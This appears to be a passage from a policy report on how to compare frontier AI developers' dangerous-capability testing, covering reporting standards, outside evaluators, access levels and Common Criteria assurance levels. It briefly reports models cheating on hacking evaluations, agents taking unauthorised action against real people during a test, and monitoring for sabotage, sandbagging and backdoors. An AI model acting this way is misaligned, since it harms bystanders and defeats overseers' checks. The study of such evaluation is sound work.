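A common reporting format would at least spare readers from having to search for these settings, as they do now. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from the sharing site Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

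The most detailed proposal for dangerous-capability tests is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues drew up with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version applies to question sets and other benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Part of the report | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The kind of attacker and ability the test concerns, the scores that would count for or against that ability, and a sample question |
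| Construction and scoring | The number and format of the questions, how the answer key was checked, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to bring out the model's ability |
| Model performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts performed and who they were, or why a human comparison would not make sense |
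| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it, and zero otherwise. On thresholds, for example, a report earns half a point if it states whether a score is strong evidence either way. To earn the full point, it must give the score ranges, explain why they were chosen, and state whether the developer set them before or after running the test.

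McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting. Novices with a science degree score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert troubleshooting skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores higher might have the skill, but the developer would need further tests to find out. This explanation lets readers judge how strong the evidence from a null result is, which they couldn't do from the score alone.

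In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most tests separately, then settled their differences with a third. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so no test could score more than 23.

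At least one report satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, but no single test came close to that total. OpenAI's report satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. At best, Anthropic satisfied 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

Leaving information out of a report could change how readers understood its results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the analysts added human scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and possibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison was rough, since the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Google DeepMind did, however, give labelled confidence intervals for its virology result, which the other two companies did not. Each company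 could have improved its report by copying something another already did.

Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. None of the companies printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The last two omissions matter most for judging depth. Without details of elicitation, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt to draw out its abilities. And a company that never commits to what would change its mind can explain away almost any result. Mowshowitz made the same complaint a year later about Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, so the problem continued after these reports.

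The comparison has limits. Its three authors had all helped to write STREAM. The companies had also published their reports before the standard existed, so the results are only a starting point and can't show whether STREAM has changed anything.

### Reporting who tested, and on what terms

STREAM focuses on the test itself and covers the testers in much less detail. The "audit cards" that Staufer and colleagues propose include more about the testers. A developer or outside evaluator would record who did the testing, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. All this could go into an existing system card.

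An audit card would include details like those that emerged about GPT-6 Astra, such as that SecureBio's agreement gave it five business days with the model. It would also list what would cause the findings to expire, such as substantial further training or a change in how people can use the model.

To see how much of this information was already public, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, written by developers and outside evaluators. They gave each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers had examined (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). Twelve of the 20 reports gave some information on the testers' expertise, but only three described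 the testers' background.

The reports were weakest on access, time and independence, which are among the main parts of depth. Readers need these details to judge how hard the tests were to pass. Scores also varied within companies. Those for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that a shared template would be useful even within a single developer.

### Reporting results with and without safeguards

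STREAM asks developers to report which safeguards were active during a test. Bowen and colleagues at the research non-profit FAR.AI want developers to also publish results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what an attacker could get from the model by stealing its weights or getting around its refusals, and tests with them show whether they work. In mid-2025 most companies reported only one or the other. OpenAI had reported both for o1, while Anthropic had published results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that refused less, but none for the versions with full safeguards.

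Bowen and colleagues demonstrated the difference on four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other three with fewer than 15%.

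Readers need both knowledge scores and refusal rates to see how the risks of o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro differ. The o1 model scored about the same as GPT-4o on knowledge but refused far more often. It refused about as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro but would be much more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards.

The demonstration was small, and the researchers call their own cut-offs for acceptable risk arbitrary. Refusing a plain request is also an easy test of safeguards, since a determined attacker would disguise the request, so Bowen and colleagues recommend that developers report how well safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. The basic argument has held up well, though. Meta's 2026 report on Muse Spark rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons with and without safeguards, and the two ratings were very different.

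### Agreeing on how to run the tests

Better reports would show how tests differ but wouldn't make them more alike. The international network that issued the July 2026 guidance is trying to make the tests themselves more similar. Formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Its guidance builds on a NIST draft that was open for public comment until the end of March 2026.

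The network separates how a tester grades answers from how the tester obtains them. Grading should always be the same for every model in a comparison. Prompts and settings are harder to standardise, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly and could make it look weaker than it is. If testers tailor the prompts to each model, they come closer to its full ability, but part of any difference in scores may come from their own skill. Under the guidance, the choice depends on the purpose of the test. Tests for dangerous capabilities usually aim to find out the most a model can do, so the deeper test will often be less standardised, which makes it hard to get both depth and comparability from the same score.

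Tailoring also risks overfitting, where the tester adjusts the prompts until they work only on the particular questions used. To prevent this, the network recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts: a handful of questions for exploring, roughly 70–80% for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for the published score. Testers should not look at the last part until they have finished adjusting the prompts.

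They should also record the number of attempts, the reasoning effort (how long the model may think before answering), whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them. Readers could then at least spot a mismatch like the one between pass@1 and pass@12.

The guidance covers automated tests that use existing question sets, but not agent tasks, human uplift trials, expert assessments, tests of safeguards or tests of how a model tends to behave. Many of its practices also suit agent tasks, such as the hacking exercises above, but these tasks raise further problems with tools and test environments. The members intend to focus particularly on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it won't settle what score should count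 as dangerous.

### How far a common format would help

A completed reporting form can show that one developer allowed 12 attempts at a task and another allowed one, or that a company tested only the version with safeguards. This would be an improvement, since many reports don't give readers enough information to tell that two results shouldn't be compared. But the form is useful only if its entries are accurate, and a developer could fill in every field and still mislead readers.

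Honest entries can be wrong too, as OpenAI's misconfigured health test showed, and a tester who doesn't notice that a model cheated will report the inflated score in good faith. Like Staufer and colleagues, McCaslin and colleagues score disclosure rather than test quality, so readers have to find any flaws themselves, and most lack the expertise to do that for a virology test.

A developer can also score well on a reporting form without testing its models well. Mamirov and colleagues scored documentation against a list of expected disclosures, giving extra weight to safety. They gave xAI about 80%, which put it in the same group as Anthropic. The expert reviewers for the July 2026 index gave xAI a D- for risk assessment and Anthropic a C+. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two exercises differ in date and scope, and Mamirov and colleagues scored much besides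 risk testing. But a buyer who saw only the 80% would get a very flattering picture of xAI's testing.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to guard against empty compliance by making their questions specific. They ask about the experience of the people who wrote the test questions and whether anyone checked the answer key independently, because a sentence of padding would satisfy a general question about whether a report describes how the developer built the test. When they wrote sample answers, a few sentences were often enough, so a good score doesn't require a long report.

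STREAM does favour longer reports in one way, however, because it counts only what appears in a single document, so that readers have all the evidence in one place. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro would lose points for omitting information that anyone can look up in the earlier report it refers to.

Some details, such as those about biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards, are too dangerous to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute addresses this problem in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) to accompany the network's guidance. It recommends openness by default, combined with "selective disclosure" to three audiences. The public would learn how the testers built and checked a sensitive dataset, and perhaps see some made-up examples, but would not see the questions. Trusted bodies such as government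 institutes could see more under suitable controls. The developer could receive the full findings, including the weaknesses it needs to fix.

STREAM has a similar arrangement. A developer loses no points for withholding a hazardous detail if it shares the detail with an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body provides a statement for the report. This also helps guard against false entries, because someone outside the company has seen part of the evidence. It helps far more if the institute states that it checked the elicitation details and found the methods sound than if it states only that it received them.

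Publishing a test's questions can also make its scores unreliable, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. ISED recommends keeping a large share of each test set private, possibly held by an impartial outside body. The tests that stay useful longest will therefore tend to be ones ordinary readers can't inspect, and no reporting format can change that. STREAM requests a single sample question, which reveals very little of the test but would still give readers a good idea of its difficulty.

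ISED also warns that rigid formats could encourage gaming and discourage better methods. This concern has some merit, since a company that knows which items count will focus on those. But some items, such as confidence intervals, are hard to game and easy to report. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

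The more immediate difficulty is getting developers to fill in the forms at all. STREAM and audit cards are voluntary, and the laws that mandate transparency reports mainly require summaries. Reuel and colleagues note that earlier forms were never widely adopted, partly because staff had to enter the same information several times. Their own system uses software to collect what is already public and flag the gaps, but it can't recover what nobody published. Where Reuel and colleagues could compare a developer's report of a result with an outsider's, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of the settings needed to repeat the test and the developers had provided none.

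Even if every developer adopted a common reporting format, readers would still be comparing scores from different tests. To get comparable scores, developers would have to run the same tests under the same conditions, or let one outside evaluator run them on every model.

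## Can outside evaluators provide the comparison?

An outside evaluator can test several developers' models with the same tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules. This removes most of the differences that make system cards hard to compare, and the evaluator has no model of its own to favour. A few organisations already do this, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025.

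Developers value outside testers for reasons other than comparison. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) mentions confirming a company's own results, adding independent methods and supplying extra expertise. An evaluator can do all of that for one developer without producing a result that readers could compare with another developer's.

### Shared tests of hacking ability

AISI's cyber ranges come closest to a common test. A range is a simulated computer network in which a model works through a chain of steps, from first access to a final goal, without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later finished the range too, and AISI found its hacking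 ability similar to Mythos Preview's, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Readers couldn't have learned this from the companies' own ratings, since Anthropic didn't give its models one for hacking.

Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error, though. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If both models had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their results would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time, so this gap is weak evidence that one model is better.

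AISI didn't test every model equally hard either. It ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each with up to 100 million tokens. Three older models had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million, so their results at the larger budget are less certain. AISI has since found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable models appear and how quickly frontier models seem to be improving. It also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

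In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no route planted by its builders for the attacker to find. The models started with network access but no login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

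GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the final goal |
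|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

All three models with Zero Energy results come from OpenAI. The results show how quickly OpenAI's models have improved, but not whether Anthropic's or Google's best models would do as well. Ranking companies by these results would penalise OpenAI because it has results and the others don't.

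The range also differed from a real target. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today, according to Help Net Security. These conditions make the attack easier in some ways, but AISI thinks that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

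A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, according to an AISI passage that Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error probably doesn't explain the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed the same exercise, but it complicates later comparisons. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. A Claude or Gemini model that attempts the new version will face a different test from the one Astra passed, so the results won't be directly comparable unless AISI runs Astra again.

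Private firms also run common tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's own tasks, some of which involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved a task in the top "Elite" group, so the tasks can still measure improvement in future models, unlike OpenAI's capture-the-flag set, which is saturated. But here too, both models are OpenAI's, so the results don't allow a comparison between developers.

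### Beyond a single score

The US government's CAISI tests models for hacking, chemical, biological and other national-security risks. In July 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought the product's defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. If CAISI had stopped earlier, it would have wrongly reported that the flaws could not be exploited. The work was tailored to one company's product, so it produced no score for comparing OpenAI with other developers.

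METR has gone further in applying one assessment to several companies. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review private evidence about how the companies control AI agents. METR looked at whether agents inside a company would have the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. Each company got a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR's approach is probably the best existing template for comparing companies as well as their products. But two companies with equally good controls could look different in public if one let METR disclose more evidence than the other.

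METR also tested the systems that watch for misbehaviour by AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. METR says each project lasted three weeks and uncovered new weaknesses. One person did the work at Anthropic, on a subset of its systems, and METR published the results in March 2026. Two people did the work at OpenAI, and the results came out in October. Counting the weaknesses found would be a poor way to compare the companies, even though the evaluator and the length of the projects were the same.

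An evaluator can also check a developer's reasoning without running any tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research. In METR's view, the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey of how people used the model revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Readers of a system card rarely get this kind of judgement, which helps them decide how far to trust a developer's conclusion.

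In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Which company's models look better depends on whether the reader considers a wrong answer worse than no answer. Such an exchange puts rival models through the same test, but each company knows how to get the best results from its own models and has a commercial interest in the outcome.

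### Which models outsiders can test

Shared tests cover only the models that evaluators can access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. A developer that can decline testing can leave the comparison without a result that readers would want.

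Evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's permission because anyone can download them. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI and CAISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and found it trailed the leading closed American models. The Future of Life Institute found no published risk testing for DeepSeek's V4 or Z.ai's GLM 5, so AISI's tests give readers information that the developers didn't. These tests come after release, though, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

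### How much access evaluators get

Outside tests vary in depth as much as developers' own tests do, mainly because evaluators' access varies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what information they get, and how long they have.

Black-box access is enough to find many dangerous abilities, especially if the developer supplies a helpful-only version and shows the model's written reasoning. The reasoning can help evaluators tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it refused. But no one can try every query, so the result depends heavily on which ones the evaluator thinks of. Black-box testing has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular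 trigger.

Grey-box access can include the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who collects 1,000 replies has less than a 10% chance of seeing it even once:

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. An evaluator who can see those probabilities can therefore calculate the 1-in-10,000 figure without waiting for the reply to appear. The method works only for replies the evaluator thinks to check. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data), which may bring out abilities that prompts alone don't.

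With white-box access, researchers can look inside a model for signs that it is lying or deliberately underperforming, even when its replies look normal. Most of the evidence for such methods comes from models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model.

A developer might tell an outside evaluator about the training data, how it will offer the model, its own test results and its safeguards. An evaluator who knew about a worrying test result, for instance, could investigate it further instead of starting from nothing.

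Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three Access Levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What the evaluator can probably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including a helpful-only one; the model's written reasoning; the option to switch filters off | An outline of the training data, the standing instructions and tools given to the model, the developer's statements about its own tests, and details of its safeguards | At least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses and some dangerous abilities |
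| AL2 | Fine-tuning, sampling settings, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Detailed tool settings and a full description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Rarer behaviour and abilities that ordinary prompts miss |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals and filters, with custom training methods | A breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, and safeguard thresholds | More than 20 business days | Hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance that replies don't reveal |

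They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant increase in ability, and AL3 where the release decision depends on the outside results. The levels describe only the access an evaluator receives. A careless team with AL3 access could still do a shallow evaluation, which is one reason not to confuse these levels with the AI Assurance Levels, which grade whole audits.

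The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues interpret it by matching the levels to three standards of practice that the Code recognises: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods.

Charnock and colleagues' case for AL1 is partly an inference from the Code, which requires signatories to give outsiders the least restricted versions of a model, with its written reasoning, for monitoring after release. They argue that sharing the same things before release would cost about as much and carry similar risks, so developers should do that too. For AL2, they cite past examples in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards and details of how they worked, and companies at times offered fine-tuning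 or token probabilities. They admit that the Code allows other readings, and that meeting "best practice" doesn't guarantee compliance.

The scale matches actual practice least well on time. AL1's 20 days come from the Code, which treats that as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators have often had far less. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An evaluation with good model access but only a week to use it wouldn't reach even AL1. That seems right, because extra access helps little without time to use it. But the level alone wouldn't show that the shortfall was in time, so readers would learn more from a report that gives model access, information and time separately.

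### AEF-1 and SecureBio's four days

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch event featured researchers from METR, SecureBio, Transluce and other organisations, published the AEF-1 standard. It sets out "minimum operating conditions" for an independent evaluation and comes with a list of questions about the conditions of the work and possible conflicts of interest.

The conditions cover access and resources, independence, control of the analysis, openness about methods, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, describes how it applies them. It asks for a version of the model close to the one users will get, and another without safeguards. It refuses any funding that depends on its findings. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers can see a report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business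 information, but they can't have results removed for being unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions.

SecureBio also keeps some questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on more widely shared questions. A large gap could mean that the model saw the shared questions in training.

SecureBio's shortened evaluation of GPT-6 Astra shows both the value and the limits of AEF-1. In its disclosure, quoted by NPR, SecureBio noted that under AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had four, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and reduced the scope of its assessment.

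Because of the standard, readers learned how little time SecureBio had, but SecureBio didn't get more time and the evaluation still went ahead. Without the disclosure, readers would have seen in a system card that SecureBio had tested the model, but not whether the work had taken four days or forty.

Four days may be enough to run tests that a team has already built. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed. Long agent tasks make this worse. The median Zero Energy run took GPT-6 Astra almost two days, so a team with four days that found a setup error after its first batch of runs would barely have time for a second.

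SecureBio's experience is common. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. They may have less time than that to test the model, since some of those days may go on agreeing terms and preparing tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, attributes the problem to evaluators' weak bargaining power, because they need a company's cooperation to test its model early and the company can release the model without them.

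### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. These embedded evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first. Faculty's planned work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic was then still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

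The two companies' press releases didn't mention the possible conflict with Accenture's other work for Anthropic, and when NPR asked about it, Accenture only pointed to the press releases. A harsh finding by Faculty's evaluators could hurt sales of a product that another part of their own firm promotes, and readers don't know what separates the two parts. This doesn't show that the evaluators would be lenient with Anthropic.

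A month later, Anthropic gave METR the fullest access any company has described so far. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

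Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier for its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The approval requirement is in tension with SecureBio's policy of publishing its own reports, so the same evaluator can work on very different terms from one review to another. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

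OpenAI's arrangements vary even more. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months at OpenAI assessing whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers, whether models have been seen trying to do so in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, which may be the first substantial white-box work by outsiders on a closed model.

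Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises these terms. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo can talk to. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these points come from the companies' and evaluators' own announcements.

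Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, before publishing anything it learned from talking to employees. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, which is hard to dispute given the published terms.

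Evaluators who rely on interviews also need staff who feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees over their handling of sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an evaluator can't easily measure what employees leave out of interviews.

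Non-profits have conflicts of interest too. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems and AI, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because anyone with the expertise has probably come into contact with the companies. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk, but a company that chooses its own evaluators can still avoid those it expects to be difficult.

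### Why developers limit access

Developers have real security reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. A helpful-only model could help a malicious evaluator carry out an attack. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Someone who learned about weaknesses in a model's filters could pass them on. Attackers also target evaluators themselves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

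Tests can also cause harm. AISI disclosed that during a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after incidents of its own, then resumed them with new requirements for the testers. Shared test environments therefore need strong isolation before evaluators run the most capable models in them.

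Charnock and colleagues think existing methods can handle most of these risks. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators use grey-box tools, and some white-box ones, through a controlled connection. It can issue accounts that expire automatically, limit each person to the information they need and record what they open. The most sensitive documents can stay in a supervised room. Evaluators can also show that they protect what they receive. METR (2026), for example, describes security tests and audits at least once a year and regular reviews of who has access to what. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider AL2 within developers' reach today. Their argument is less convincing for AL3, where a leak could expose much more and some privacy tools are still slow or awkward to use.

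Staff time is another constraint. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and remove sensitive material, and the people who know how to do this are often busy with the release. A standard set of terms would shorten negotiations, and a dedicated contact person would reduce the demands on engineers. Working with evaluators would still take some staff time, but not much for companies of this size.

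Release schedules are harder to change. Waiting 20 business days could delay a launch by a month, and the developer may alter the model in the meantime, so the evaluators end up testing an outdated version. Charnock and colleagues suggest that better information or deeper model access could partly make up for a short test; token probabilities, for example, allow more precise results from fewer samples. Embedded evaluators could avoid some of the rush because they can follow a model through training instead of waiting for a nearly finished version.

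Protecting trade secrets conflicts most sharply with comparing developers. In the talks on embedded evaluators, developers worried that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, one proposal was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect the companies' research, but it would keep the people who know one developer's systems best from applying the same judgement to another's. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it had to use separate teams that couldn't share what they learned, it could still give them the same questions and criteria, but readers would have to trust that both teams applied them the same way.

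## How do other sectors grade the depth of checking?

Separate teams can reach comparable conclusions about rival firms if they use a shared scale for how deeply they check. Several sectors have such scales. Smart card buyers, aviation regulators, chemical plant operators and investors reading sustainability reports can each look up a level and see roughly how much checking it involves.

The levels mean different things, though. An accountant's "reasonable assurance" describes work the accountant has already done. "Level A" aircraft software is software in which a fault could cause a catastrophe, so the developer has to check it more thoroughly than other software.

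### Common Criteria and the EU's cybersecurity levels

The Common Criteria (2022) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Government bodies from 12 countries contributed to the 2022 version. An evaluation starts with a security target, a document that describes the product's intended use, the threats it faces and the security requirements it is supposed to meet. A laboratory then checks the product against this document. The evaluation may cover only part of the product.

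Two developers could write very different security targets for similar products. A protection profile reduces this problem by setting requirements for a category of products, such as payment terminals, regardless of how each manufacturer builds them. If two products follow the same profile, laboratories have tested them against the same core requirements.

The evaluation assurance level (EAL) describes how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims. Each of the seven levels includes at least as much checking as the one below it.

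| Level | What it adds | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The laboratory tests the product against its specification, reads the user guidance and searches public sources for known weaknesses | None specified |
| EAL2 | The developer supplies design information and its own test results; the laboratory confirms a sample of them and analyses the product for weaknesses | Basic |
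| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage, and controls against tampering during development | Basic |
| EAL4 | A more detailed design, and examination of part of the implementation (for software, its source code) | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Design descriptions in a semi-formal notation, and a more structured design that is easier to analyse | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of selected security policies, and a simple, layered design | High |
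| EAL7 | More extensive use of formal methods; the laboratory confirms all the developer's test results instead of a sample | High |

The steps between levels are uneven. EAL3 covers more of the product and its development than EAL2 but assumes no stronger attacker, and EAL7 differs from EAL6 in the same way. An EAL1 evaluation has 13 components, such as independent testing or a review of the user guidance. EAL2 has 19 and EAL7 has 26. Some components also get harder at higher levels. For example, the search for weaknesses is a survey of public information at EAL1 and an "advanced methodical" analysis at EAL6.

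Cost limits the level most products can reach. A laboratory can complete an EAL1 evaluation cheaply and without the developer's help. EAL4 is probably the highest level a developer can afford to reach with an existing product line, because the levels above it require specialist security engineering from the start. EAL7 is currently practical only for products with a narrow security function. A low level may therefore reflect a product's size and age as much as its developer's attitude to security.

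Developers can add components to a level if they justify them, but they can't remove any and still claim the level. Without that rule, developers could claim EAL4 for two products even if only one had its source code checked. In 2026, a newer edition replaced ISO/IEC (2022), ISO's own edition of these levels.

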